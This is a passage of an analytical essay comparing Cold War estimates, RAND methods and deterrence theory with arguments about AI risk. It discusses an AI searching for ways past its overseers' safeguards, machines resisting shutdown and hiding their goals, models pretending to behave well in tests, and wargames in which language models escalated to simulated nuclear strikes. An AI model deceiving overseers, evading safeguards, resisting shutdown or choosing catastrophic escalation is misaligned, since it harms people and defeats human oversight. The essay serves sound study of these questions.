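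But ignorance doesn't explain why the errors ran in one direction. Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, says analysts also leaned toward worst-case assumptions because they thought these more prudent than optimistic ones. They reasoned that an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance. This is an argument about how much to buy, but the analysts let it shape their estimates of the threat. If an analyst believes there are 50 missiles and reports 100 to be safe, and a general who doesn't know this doubles the figure again, the country prepares for 200 missiles though nobody decided that it should. Garthoff says nobody directly asked whether policy should address the most likely threat or the most dangerous one.

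Institutional interest probably explains some of the spread. The Air Force, which flew the bombers and was building missiles, gave the highest figure in every row of the table. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave low figures. Those figures were closer to the truth, but they also suited the two services, so their accuracy doesn't prove impartiality. Interest can't explain all of the spread, though, because intelligence officers at the State Department, which had no missiles to buy, went nearly as high as the Air Force.

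The Air Force's reasoning is the part most relevant to AI. In June 1961 its intelligence chief argued that Soviet leaders needed a clear military advantage to eliminate the United States, the main obstacle to a Communist world, and that this aim was the major factor in how they planned their forces. He then treated Soviet secrecy and gaps in American intelligence coverage as reasons to believe the Soviets had more missiles. When the Soviet Union stopped testing ICBMs for a long stretch of 1958 and 1959, the Air Force took the pause as a sign that the missile worked and was being deployed. It would presumably have found steady testing alarming too. The Army's intelligence chief had already objected in 1960 that much of the missing evidence was evidence against a large program, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

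This was close to an optimizer model of the Soviet government. It assumed that Soviet leaders had one overriding goal and predicted that they would build whatever served it. But they had decided to deploy very few of their first ICBMs, which were powerful but cumbersome, and wait for a smaller design. The CIA and most other agencies were more careful with such models. In 1960 they calculated how many missiles a Soviet planner would need to cripple the American bomber bases, then declined to base a forecast on the answer because it changed too much with the assumptions. A defender of decision theory can fairly add that a maximizer with an accurate view of costs would also have waited for a better missile. The Air Force's mistake was to leave out the costs and Soviet leaders' other goals.

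A rule of discounting every alarm would have failed as well. American estimates had given the Soviet Union about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, with much help from espionage. Analysts then overestimated Soviet strength. In August 1950 a CIA memorandum credited the Soviet Union with 25 bombs available for use against the United States, when according to Garthoff it had no stockpile of ready weapons. In the 1960s analysts generally tended to underestimate Soviet forces, according to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*. Worst-case reasoning explains the missile gap well, but it can't account for errors in both directions. Analysts who knew little seem to have given too much weight to their most recent surprise.

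### RAND's atmosphere

Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, bases his comparison of RAND with the AI risk community on the missile gap and draws heavily on Ellsberg's memoir. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks during his first summer at RAND, in 1958. He and another young economist, Alain Enthoven, didn't join the generous retirement plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect. When Ellsberg first ventured an opinion in a meeting, Herman Kahn told him he was absolutely wrong. Ellsberg was delighted, because he felt at home with people who argued like that. He and his colleagues believed they understood the danger better than the generals or the president.

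Belfield recognized the urgency, the blunt arguments and the sense of mission. He had even heard people worried about AI give the same reason for ignoring their pensions. He fears that they will one day convince themselves that a rival is racing to build a dangerous AI, push their own government to do the same, and learn too late that the rival was never racing. He thinks the Manhattan Project, which began from fear of a German bomb, was a similar mistake. He advises experts to get good evidence of a rival's program before they support a race, and to be wary of secrecy, which helped sustain belief in the missile gap.

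This is sound advice about races, but it has limited bearing on the optimizer model. Belfield himself worries about misaligned AI, and the false belief in his story concerns a rival's plans. A group's atmosphere also can't show whether its alarm is false. Wohlstetter worked among the same driven people, and the weakness he found in the bomber bases was real. The September 1961 estimate reduced the apparent threat to bases in America, but it also confirmed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe. The intelligence agencies produced the inflated figures, and RAND's analysts took them as given. Ellsberg said that the new number undermined nearly all the classified studies he had read and worked on for years. RAND's hard work and open argument had done little to protect it from bad data that everybody shared.

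### Opponents and bad odds

AI safety writers have also examined their own use of worst cases. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) distinguishes several reasons for assuming that things will go badly and says that researchers often conflate them. Some are reasons to expect a bad outcome, while others only help people decide what to build or where to work.

Worst-case reasoning can serve as a design standard. Cryptographers design codes on the assumption that an eavesdropper reads every message. They know this is usually false, but a code that is safe under that assumption is also safe when nobody is listening, and the reverse doesn't hold. For the same reason, an AI researcher might design a training method that doesn't rely on tools for seeing inside the system, even if she expects to have some. The most similar Cold War method is a fortiori analysis.

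Another reason is about where effort does the most good. Suppose that the probability of catastrophe, p, falls along a logistic (S-shaped) curve as safety research advances. A small advance then reduces p by an amount proportional to

p × (1 − p)

This equals 0.25 when p is 50 per cent and about 0.01 when p is 1 per cent or 99 per cent, so the same advance is worth about 25 times as much at 50 per cent. A researcher who thinks the overall risk is low should therefore often study situations worse than she expects, while one who thinks it is high should study situations better than she expects. Shlegeris attributes the point about high risk to Yudkowsky. An outsider who reads research projects as predictions will misjudge both researchers.

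Far-fetched dangers can also add up. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will infiltrate the team that labels an AI's training data, but he thinks there may be 100 scenarios about as plausible. If each independently had a 1 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 63 per cent. That is a reason to assign a few people to prevent such scenarios, but it would be a reason for a gloomy forecast only if somebody could defend the 1 per cent figure.

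Yudkowsky has urged AI researchers to adopt a security mindset, which means asking how a system might fail if something were trying to make it fail, and demanding a strong argument that it can't. Shlegeris agrees with him about cases where the AI itself is looking for a way past its overseers. If ten clever people check the proposals of a hostile and more capable machine, it will probably find a harmful one that they miss, even though harmful proposals are a tiny fraction of all possible ones. If the reviewers close 999 of 1,000 ways around a safeguard, they remove nearly all the risk from random failures but almost none of the risk from a machine that can find the last one.

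An opponent can also do things the planner left out of her model. Kahn and Mann showed their Air Force students a defense that did well until the enemy launched missiles from beyond the range of the guns around each target. This wasted all the money spent on those guns, although the enemy's aim also got worse. In a passage that Isegoria reproduces, Kahn and Mann explained that they had kept to their model, but "it may be disastrous when the enemy doesn't".

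Training is different because the procedure developers use, stochastic gradient descent, is not an adversary. It adjusts a system in small steps to improve its score. Some researchers argue that it will probably produce a misaligned AI because most of the systems it could find are misaligned. Shlegeris points out that this argument depends on the proportions. If half of those systems were safe, developers would have an even chance of getting a safe one. The possibility of a dangerous system that passes every test proves little, because a system that nobody has created can't influence anything. He admits that he made this kind of mistake himself and noticed it only the day before he wrote.

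A simple formula connects them. Let f be the fraction of available options that are harmful, and suppose that a system tries k of them at random and takes any harmful one it finds. The probability of harm is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If f is one in 1,000, a single try gives a 0.1 per cent chance of harm, a thousand tries give 63 per cent, and ten thousand give more than 99.99 per cent. Training that draws one system from a mixed set is like a single try, while an opponent who keeps trying is closer to the ten thousand. The worst case is the limit as the number of tries, k, grows, so it is a good approximation for systems that search widely and a very bad one for systems that don't. The formula also holds only if the system would choose harm once it found the chance.

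### Whether assuming an opponent begs the question

A critic can object that the argument for AI risk is circular because its proponents treat the machine as an enemy, show that an enemy this capable would win, and conclude that the machine is dangerous.

The objection fails against the design standard. Shlegeris claims that an AI would search for weaknesses if it were misaligned, and a developer can ask whether a safeguard would stop such an AI without believing that she has built one. Safeguards also face human opponents, since criminals and hostile governments will look for ways to misuse an AI whatever its own goals are.

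But even a design standard has to specify what the opponent can do. Cryptographers, for example, assume an eavesdropper who can read every message but not anyone's mind. No safeguard can pass a test against an opponent that can do anything, so such a test can't distinguish good safeguards from bad ones. Wohlstetter similarly complained that some military studies held the enemy's intentions and capabilities fixed while others put no constraints on the enemy.

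The objection is much stronger against a forecast. Anyone who claims that a hostile AI is likely has to show that training tends to produce one, and can't just assume an opponent. Omohundro and Bostrom did offer an independent argument that a wide range of goals would give a machine reasons to resist shutdown and gather resources. But their argument uses the optimizer model, so a critic who doubts that real systems will be maximizers can also doubt that the opponent will exist. The missile gap shows that a forecast can be wrong even when the opponent is real. Soviet leaders were hostile and capable of looking for American weaknesses, but they chose not to build the force that the Air Force expected.

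Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the "default outcome" of building a superintelligence is also a forecast of what will happen unless people act to prevent it. It needs evidence about the systems that training produces, which neither the cryptographer's habits nor the value of working on hard cases provides. Shlegeris says that people who disagree about such a claim should argue about what the distribution looks like. Counting the possible systems won't settle this, because training may be more likely to find some than others. If 90 per cent of them were misaligned but training was ten times as likely to find any given safe one, the developers would get a safe system 53 per cent of the time. Training could equally favor misaligned systems, and then the chance of getting one would be above 90 per cent. A forecaster should also be able to say what evidence would lower her estimate. If she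 takes good behavior in tests as a sign of safety in a weak machine and of cunning in a strong one, she is reasoning about tests as the Air Force reasoned about the pause in Soviet launches. She may be right, since a capable machine could have a reason to pretend, but then her confidence must rest on something other than the tests.

### Worst cases and the four conditions

The charge of inherited error fits worst-case reasoning better than it fits abstraction. Expected utility accounts for probabilities, but the analysts leave out how likely it is that the opponent has the aims and means they imagine, so the fault is theirs rather than the theory's. This omission misled Cold War analysts, and the declassified estimates document the bad advice that resulted, though poor intelligence and rivalry between the services share the blame. Worst-case reasoning therefore largely meets the second condition,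 which was harder to establish for limited computation and incomplete preferences.

The third condition divides the AI literature. Advice to build safeguards that would hold against a hostile machine doesn't depend on the omission, because it requires only that such a machine be possible and the precaution practical. A forecast of catastrophe does depend on it, unless the forecaster argues from evidence about training that the machine would be hostile, rather than assuming it. Yudkowsky attempts such an argument in his 2022 list, when he denies that a system trained on a reward will have that reward as its goal.

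The distinctions in Shlegeris's post correct for the omission, which the intelligence estimates did not do. One reader commented that they had cleared up a confusion he hadn't known he had, while another found the post fairly banal. But Shlegeris wrote it because he thought his colleagues often made the mistake, and RAND still believed in the missile gap despite Kahn and Mann's list of pitfalls. Analysts finally corrected the Soviet numbers using photographs of the launch sites.

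## The place of judgment

Judgment is the ability to decide well in a particular case when no rule fixes the answer. Correcting the Soviet missile estimates required it, because someone had to decide what the photographs showed. Historians of Cold War rationality say that formal rules pushed judgment aside, and a critic can make the same complaint about the AI risk literature in two ways. AI risk analysts may neglect judgment in their own reasoning, trusting calculation where they should trust experience. Or they may imagine a machine without judgment, which can outwit humanity but can't see that its goal isn't worth pursuing. These complaints need separate answers, because how carefully analysts reason doesn't determine whether they describe the machine correctly.

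### Formulas and clinicians

The complaint about analysts assumes that judgment would serve them better than calculation. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave reasons to doubt this in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether an expert or a formula, given the same information about a person, would better predict outcomes such as whether a prisoner will break parole or a depressed patient will attempt suicide. He concluded that the formula would never do worse.

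In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) describes the earliest study Meehl found. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 factors that seemed relevant to parole, such as age, type of offense and whether the man had ever held a job. He scored each factor 0 or 1 and added up the scores. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favorable factors reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess then compared his rule with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men. Predictions that a man would keep his parole were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time for the two psychiatrists and 86 per cent for the rule. Predictions of a violation were right 30 and 51 per cent of the time for the psychiatrists and 51 per cent for the rule. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the rule gave a prediction for every man.

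Later studies mostly agreed. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), combined 136 comparisons from research on health and behavior. The formula was substantially more accurate in 63 of them, the clinician in 8, and the other 65 were close to ties. On average the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. Grove and colleagues found the formula clearly more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of comparisons, depending on the method of analysis.

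Recht thinks this result is almost true by definition once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average. Sort people into groups with identical recorded data, x. Let n_x be the number of people in a group, N the total number, and q_x the fraction of the group for whom the outcome occurs. If p(x) is the prediction for that group and S(p, y) is the score for predicting p when the outcome is y (1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't), the average score is

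S_avg = Σ (n_x / N) × [q_x × S(p(x), 1) + (1 − q_x) × S(p(x), 0)]

The best prediction for each group therefore depends only on q_x, the outcome's rate in that group. Forecasters often use the Brier score, (p − y)², where lower is better. Under this score, the best prediction is q_x itself.

Suppose 100 prisoners have identical files and 30 of them reoffend. A table that gives each prisoner a 30 per cent chance of reoffending has a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A psychiatrist who distrusts the table gives half of the prisoners a 10 per cent chance and the other half 50 per cent. If his hunches are unrelated to who reoffends, he scores 0.25, which is worse than the table. If he has noticed a real difference, so that 5 prisoners in the first half reoffend and 25 in the second, he scores 0.17, which is better.

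Meehl accepted that clinicians sometimes notice things a table leaves out. In his example, a professor goes to the movies on 90 per cent of Fridays, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will rightly ignore that figure. Meehl argued that a clinician who claims this kind of insight must show it by counting how often his exceptions turn out to be right. Confidence is not enough to show it, because the psychiatrist who scores 0.17 may feel as sure as the one who scores 0.25.

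The mathematics proves less than Recht suggests, because nobody knows q_x for certain before the outcomes occur. Only evidence can show whether a table of past cases estimates q_x closely enough for new ones, and a rule as crude as Burgess's might easily have failed. Recht himself warns that such rules become less accurate as populations change, and that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades after they stop working well.

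### Tasks that somebody can score

Meehl thought clinicians indispensable for open-ended questions and never wanted to abolish them. His result applies only when a question has a few possible answers, a machine can read the data, and success is measured by an average. Recht calls a contest between clinicians and machines on these terms rigged, because its organizers have already put the problem into a form that suits the machine. He adds that the average isn't what matters most to the person a decision affects.

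In his book he extends this into a general argument about machines and people, which Farrell quotes in Programmable Mutter. If we can measure why people do better than machines at some task, engineers can use the measurement to build a machine that does better than people. If we can't specify the actions, outcomes and measures clearly, we can't mechanize the task at all. Farrell applies this argument to claims that AI is overtaking humanity. A fair test needs a clear goal and good data, and machines are likely to win at tasks that have both, so a long list of victories is little evidence about everything else people do.

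The weak point is the claim that nobody can mechanize what nobody can specify. Farrell notes that engineers never managed to define good driving as a clean statistical outcome, yet through sheer effort they have made self-driving cars far more plausible than they were. Language models are a bigger problem for the claim, because developers can measure how well a model predicts text, and a model trained on that measure can attempt many kinds of work that nobody scored during training.

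By 2026 this included work with no short list of right answers. Recht's example of coding agents that speed up programs still fits his argument, because speed is easy to measure. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who study nuclear escalation with wargames, describe uses that fit it less well. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), they recommend language models for inventing crisis scenarios, anticipating what players will ask, and finding patterns in hundreds of pages of notes from post-game discussions. But this is the opinion of two experts, and they don't report a trial in which models competed with experienced game designers. To run one, somebody would have to decide how to score scenarios, and Recht could then say that the task had become measurable.

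His argument is therefore better as a warning about what tests can prove than as a claim about the limits of machines. It also offers little reassurance about AI risk, because a machine that excelled at every task with a clear score, including finding flaws in other people's software, might be dangerous even if its judgment elsewhere was mediocre.

### Expert judgment at RAND and in AI forecasting

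Meehl's formulas need a record of past cases, which doesn't exist for machines more capable than people. RAND's analysts also lacked such a record for nuclear war, and they developed two methods of collecting expert judgment.

In the early 1950s Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked a small panel of experts to take the position of a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a given amount. The experts answered questionnaires separately, learned what considerations the others had raised, and revised their answers over several rounds. Dalkey and Helmer designed the procedure, later called the Delphi method, to keep a senior or talkative expert from swaying the rest. The estimates moved closer together, but that doesn't show they became more accurate, because people who exchange information can come to share a mistake.

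RAND's political-military games relied on judgment even more. In the mid-1950s, Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier had specialists on various countries play the governments they studied, and referees, rather than a formula, decided what followed from each move. Panda and Reddie explain that such games are valuable for showing how and why players make their decisions, as well as what they decide. Proud Prophet, a US wargame held in 1983, ended in a simulated nuclear exchange. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the game shocked its participants and helped turn American policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. Kahn had described escalation as a ladder of 44 rungs, which makes it easy to imagine a government choosing where to stop, and a game with human players could test whether people would stop there.

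Writers on AI risk have close equivalents of these methods. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six claims and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The claims run from whether people will be able to build the relevant systems to whether the loss of human control would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying them gave

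0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

or about 5 per cent. The multiplication is formal, but every number in it is a judgment. Someone who replaced both figures of 0.40 with 0.80 would get 21 per cent without making any mistake in arithmetic, and Carlsmith later raised his own overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Surveys collect the same sort of judgment from more people. When AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question described the cause. Unlike Dalkey and Helmer's panel, the respondents didn't see one another's reasons and revise their answers. Scenario exercises are closer to the political games. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors used wargames to help write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025 about the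 development of superintelligence and its consequences. Such an exercise can reveal a possibility that its designers had overlooked, but it can't show how likely that possibility is, since different players might have made different moves.

AI forecasters' estimates consist almost entirely of judgment, so they can't be faulted for neglecting it. A better criticism is that multiplying judgments together can make them look like measurements. Meehl would have asked how often the same people had been right about similar questions before. Forecasters can answer that for short-term predictions about AI, but nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction.

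### Whether a wise machine would keep an absurd goal

A system able to outwit every government on Earth would understand people very well, including why nobody wants the planet turned into paperclips. Critics of Bostrom's machine argue that it would therefore see that its goal was absurd and give it up. If they are right, the machine is impossible, because any system intelligent enough to defeat us would also question its reason for doing so.

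Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that high intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, contradicts this. It relies on the difference between understanding a norm and being motivated to follow it. A swindler needs to know what honesty requires and how honest people talk, but that knowledge doesn't make him honest. People who learn that craving sugar suited their ancestors, who were often short of food, still crave it. A machine could likewise predict exactly what we would say about its goal and use that prediction to hide the goal from us. To stop pursuing paperclips, it would need another motive that conflicts with making them, and skill at planning doesn't supply one. Judged by its present goal, giving up that goal is a bad plan because it would lead to fewer paperclips.

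Philosophers who follow David Hume will readily accept this, since he held that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act. Others think that a fully rational agent who grasped a moral truth would be moved by it. Bostrom doesn't have to refute them, because by intelligence he means only skill at reaching goals. He cites Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday, and who would accept agony on a Tuesday to avoid mild pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom can agree and still call the man intelligent, because the man may be extremely good at getting what he wants.

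This defense defines intelligence without including wisdom, and a critic can ask whether a machine could be intelligent in that sense without also being wise. Taking over a country, for example, would require a great deal of judgment about whom to trust, which rule to break and when a plan has stopped making sense. But this is all judgment about means, which able generals have used to serve terrible causes. The critic has to show that a machine with good judgment about means would also have good judgment about ends.

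In systems trained on human writing, knowledge of what people value and a tendency to act on it might come from the same training. Human writing describes norms, and much of it is also written by people who are following them, such as a doctor breaking bad news gently or a colleague admitting a mistake. A model that learns to continue this writing learns to respond as those people would, and developers then train it further on ratings that reward considerate answers. The orthogonality thesis doesn't rule this out, because it is a claim about which combinations of ability and goal are possible in principle, not about which ones the usual training methods tend to produce.

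A defender of Bostrom can answer that human writing also includes the work of swindlers and fanatics, and that a model learns to continue their writing too. Which writers it resembles when it acts may depend on its later training and its situation.

### Language models as nuclear powers

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of defense studies at King's College London, tested language models in a situation where one of the clearest norms applies, the norm against using nuclear weapons. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

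On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention, and chose an action that could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options, adapted from Kahn's ladder, that ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the options, but each option also had a hidden number for the analysis, such as 0 for returning to the starting line, 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a tactical nuclear strike and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. In general, the side that chose the higher option gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Twelve games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine could run to 40.

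The table gives Payne's results. The wins leave out games between copies of the same model, and the percentages include them.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached 450 or higher | Games in which it reached 850 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% |

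At least one side reached 450 or higher in 95 per cent of the games, and 850 or higher in 76 per cent. Three games ended in strategic nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or withdrawing. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting line, which accounted for about 7 per cent of all actions.

Many newspapers reported the 95 per cent figure as the rate at which AI uses nuclear weapons. Payne does describe it as tactical nuclear use, but the options numbered 850 and 950 are threats against cities, so a model could pass 450 without firing anything. King's College London's own announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applied the same figure to threats. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) says a headline accurately described the models as more willing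 than people to start a nuclear war. The games can't support that comparison because no people played in them.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects to a rule that Payne added to imitate the confusion of war. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level option, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the simulation would replace it with one up to three rungs higher, and never with a lower one. This happened 46 times and produced two of the three strategic wars, when the simulation raised GPT-5.2's choices of 950 and 725 to 1,000. Only Gemini chose strategic war. Payne reports all this, yet elsewhere he writes that GPT "proved willing to reach 1000".

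The scoring and the instructions also pushed the models toward escalation. A side that chose the lower option generally lost ground, and in one scenario the models read that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. This is an example of what Recht calls metrical determinism, in which the scoring method fixes in advance which behavior will look best. Other designs can give different results. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a border crisis between two nuclear powers played by AI models. The two sides made nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, at least until the experimenters gave one of them new tactical nuclear weapons.

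Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat games without human players as wargames, because wargames exist to study human judgment. They accept that such games are evidence about language models, which is all we need for the question about the machine. AI Frontiers adds that no political leader would hand a launch decision to an AI. That is a good reason not to read the games as a forecast of nuclear war, but they are still evidence of how models treat a norm they understand.

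The games support Bostrom's distinction on that point, because recognizing the danger didn't determine what Claude did. Playing against a copy of itself, Claude wrote that the two sides were in an extremely dangerous spiral and that any further escalation risked catastrophe, then ordered a campaign of multiple nuclear strikes. In a game against Gemini, it recognized the same kind of spiral and backed down.

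GPT-5.2 is better evidence for the rejoinder. In games without a deadline, it held back even when it was losing and had detected that its opponents were exploiting its restraint, so it wasn't simply maximizing its chance of winning. With a deadline, the median of its highest choices rose from 175 to 900, but it still described its strikes as limited to military targets and never chose strategic war. Payne suspects that training on human ratings gave the model a tendency to avoid escalation, which enough pressure can overcome, though he says nobody outside OpenAI can prove it. Panda and Reddie reverse this hypothesis, reporting it as a claim that such training makes models eager to escalate.

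Gemini's games against GPT-5.2 resemble the case of the professor's broken leg. On what proved to be the last turn of one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's pattern of bluffing might conceal a real strike, but it still predicted only a threat, based on GPT-5.2's earlier moves. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning, which the accident rule turned into strategic war. The models' forecasts were fairly good on average but failed when changed circumstances made past behavior a poor guide.

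Panda and Reddie think the models' aggression came largely from the text they were trained on. Schelling, Kahn and other classic writers on nuclear strategy analyzed threats and resolve at length, and few people have written about how to accept defeat when the alternative is nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. If this explanation is right, these models inherited Cold War strategy more literally than any writer on AI risk has. It would also mean that human writing can pass on dispositions as well as knowledge, as the rejoinder to Bostrom supposes, though not always the dispositions we would choose.

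### Judgment and the charge of inherited error

If the charge is that analysts leave out judgment, it fails the first of the four conditions, which is that the model omits something. RAND deliberately collected expert judgment, and forecasts of AI catastrophe depend on it. Judgment was also partly to blame for the missile gap, because intelligence officers without direct evidence relied on their sense of the pace of the Soviet program. A narrower version of the charge has some support, since the AI forecasts lack a record of how reliable such judgments are, and the missile estimates had a similar problem. This version damages any argument that needs the probability of catastrophe to be 5 per cent rather than 1 or 20, but it does much less damage to an argument that needs only a serious possibility. Carlsmith allowed for the problem by calling his probabilities rough and subjective, but readers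 who repeat his final number usually leave out that caveat.

As a complaint about the machine, the charge clearly meets the first condition, because the optimizer model leaves out judgment about ends. The Cold War parallel is looser. Soviet leaders held back their first missile to wait for a better one, which Air Force intelligence didn't expect, but that decision was mostly about means. The third condition, that the conclusion depends on the omission, holds if machines that understood our norms would also act on them reliably. GPT-5.2's restraint weakened when restraint put it at a disadvantage, which suggests that adding some judgment to the optimizer model would reduce the danger without removing it.

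Bostrom also stated the omission openly and argued for it, which makes it a disputed assumption rather than an oversight. To overturn it, critics would need evidence that the values a system learns from human writing still guide it when they conflict with its goal. Payne's games are too few and too artificial to settle this, but GPT-5.2 would have looked safely restrained to anyone who tested it only in games without a deadline.

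## How an idealized model of an agent can be tested

In the 1980s, political scientists argued about another idealized agent, the government in rational deterrence theory. According to the theory, a government attacks only if it expects to gain, so a credible threat of retaliation should stop it. But researchers who studied particular crises found leaders who ignored warnings or reacted to them violently. Defenders of the theory answered that it was never an account of how leaders think. Defenders of the optimizer model say much the same about machines, and the deterrence dispute lasted long enough to show the consequences of that answer.

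### Leaders who didn't calculate

In the best-known defense, *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies* (1989), the political scientists Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal accepted that the case studies were impressive history but called their tests of the theory "so biased as to be useless". The critics had mostly studied crises, which begin only after deterrence has partly failed, so they largely missed the cases where deterrence had prevented a crisis.

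Achen and Snidal admitted in a footnote that they disagreed about whether leaders often make rough calculations of expected utility or whether the theory is hopeless as a description of their conscious thinking. They held that both views were consistent with the theory as long as leaders' behavior followed its axioms, which is Friedman's as-if defense. They also distrusted leaders' accounts of their own reasons, so if a theory fails a test based on stated preferences, either the theory or the statements could be wrong.

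They also made a more damaging admission, quoting their colleague Harrison Wagner's remark that "the rational theory of deterrence" didn't exist because nobody had worked out a fully satisfactory version of the game. They thought the theory's main conclusions could be foreseen anyway, just as people could believe Newton's laws without fully understanding gravity.

*Perfect Deterrence Theory* identifies a contradiction in the classical theory of nuclear deterrence, which often represented a standoff as the game of Chicken. If neither state attacks, each gets 3. If one attacks and the other gives way, the attacker gets 4 and the other gets 2. If both attack, each gets 1. Peace isn't an equilibrium of this game, because either state can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by attacking. A rational state also wouldn't carry out a threat to fight back, since it gets 2 by giving way and 1 by fighting.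 To explain the long nuclear peace, the classical theory therefore had to treat each government as rational when it is deterred and irrational when it threatens mutual destruction. This contradiction can be found without studying any actual crisis, and the as-if defense doesn't repair it.

Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, who had written some of the case studies, replied that the theory had no empirical foundation. Lebow also argued that reformulating it would not bring its predictions closer to observed behavior. Other critics wanted a broader theory that included inducements as well as threats. If the theory is about behavior, the obvious way to settle the dispute is to count how often threats work.

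### How often threats worked

*What Makes Deterrence Work?* (Huth and Russett, 1984) tested an expected-utility model on 54 historical cases. In each, one state threatened another, and a third, the defender, tried to protect the target with a threat of its own. Defenders succeeded more often when they had close economic and political ties to the target and a favorable local balance of forces. Nuclear weapons, a formal alliance and firmness in earlier crises had no systematic effect on success. So a formal model could produce results unwelcome to some of the strategists who used such models.

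In a revised set of 58 cases, Huth and Russett counted 34 successes, or almost 60 per cent. Lebow and Stein went through both sets case by case. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, reports that they examined 67 cases and accepted only ten as genuine attempts at deterrence, though his figures for how many they discarded vary between 41 and 53. They found at most two successes, Munich in 1938 and Egypt's effort in 1967 to stop Israel from attacking Syria, and called even these partial or short-lived. They had also counted an American warning to Turkey in 1964 not to invade Cyprus. Huth and Russett pointed out that the United States had threatened to suspend economic aid, not to fight, so the case didn't meet the definition that both sides accepted.

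The disagreement was about what counted as evidence of intention. Huth and Russett relied on visible government actions, such as threats and troop movements. Lebow and Stein replied that governments move troops for many reasons, and they wanted documents or other historical evidence that the challenger seriously meant to attack. Huth and Russett objected that Lebow and Stein had no fixed rules for interpreting such evidence, so a researcher who already knew how a crisis had ended might infer intentions that fit the outcome.

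### Why success leaves so little evidence

When deterrence works, no attack occurs, but there may be no attack for other reasons too. Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, describe how President Sukarno of Indonesia threatened to take West Irian, the western half of New Guinea, from the Dutch by force, while his chief of staff warned that no invasion was possible before the middle of 1962. The two sides reached a political settlement before the Indonesian army expected to be ready. An observer who saw a threat followed by no invasion could easily credit a Dutch counterthreat for a delay that had to do with logistics.

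Researchers also disagree about what counts as successful deterrence. Huth and Russett counted the Berlin blockade of 1948 as an American success because the Soviet Union didn't attack, while Alexander George and Richard Smoke counted it as a failure because the blockade happened. Achen and Snidal found that three studies treated the 1958 crisis over Quemoy, an island off the Chinese coast, differently. Russett called it a success, George and Smoke called it a failure, and Lebow left it out because he thought it wasn't acute enough.

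One way around the problem is to compare all pairs of countries, including those that never had a crisis. But many pairs have no hostile intentions to deter, and including them makes deterrence look weaker than it is. In Achen and Snidal's illustration, an alliance with the same superpower seems to reduce the chance of war between two countries by 10 per cent. If half the pairs never had hostile intentions, the whole reduction comes from the other half, where it is 20 per cent.

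The deeper problem Fearon found is that governments choose which crises to enter. A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down faces criticism at home, so an opportunist who would give way if the other side resisted has a reason not to make one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 opportunists and 20 determined states are each considering a challenge. If the defender looks weak, all 100 go ahead. When the defender surprises them with a threat, the 80 opportunists give up, so the threat succeeds in 80 per cent of crises. If the defender looks strong, perhaps only 4 opportunists and 16 determined states challenge it, and its threat stops 4 of 20, or 20 per cent. The strong defender avoids 80 crises and suffers 16 attacks instead of 20, but anyone who counts only the crises that occur will conclude that threats from strong defenders usually fail.

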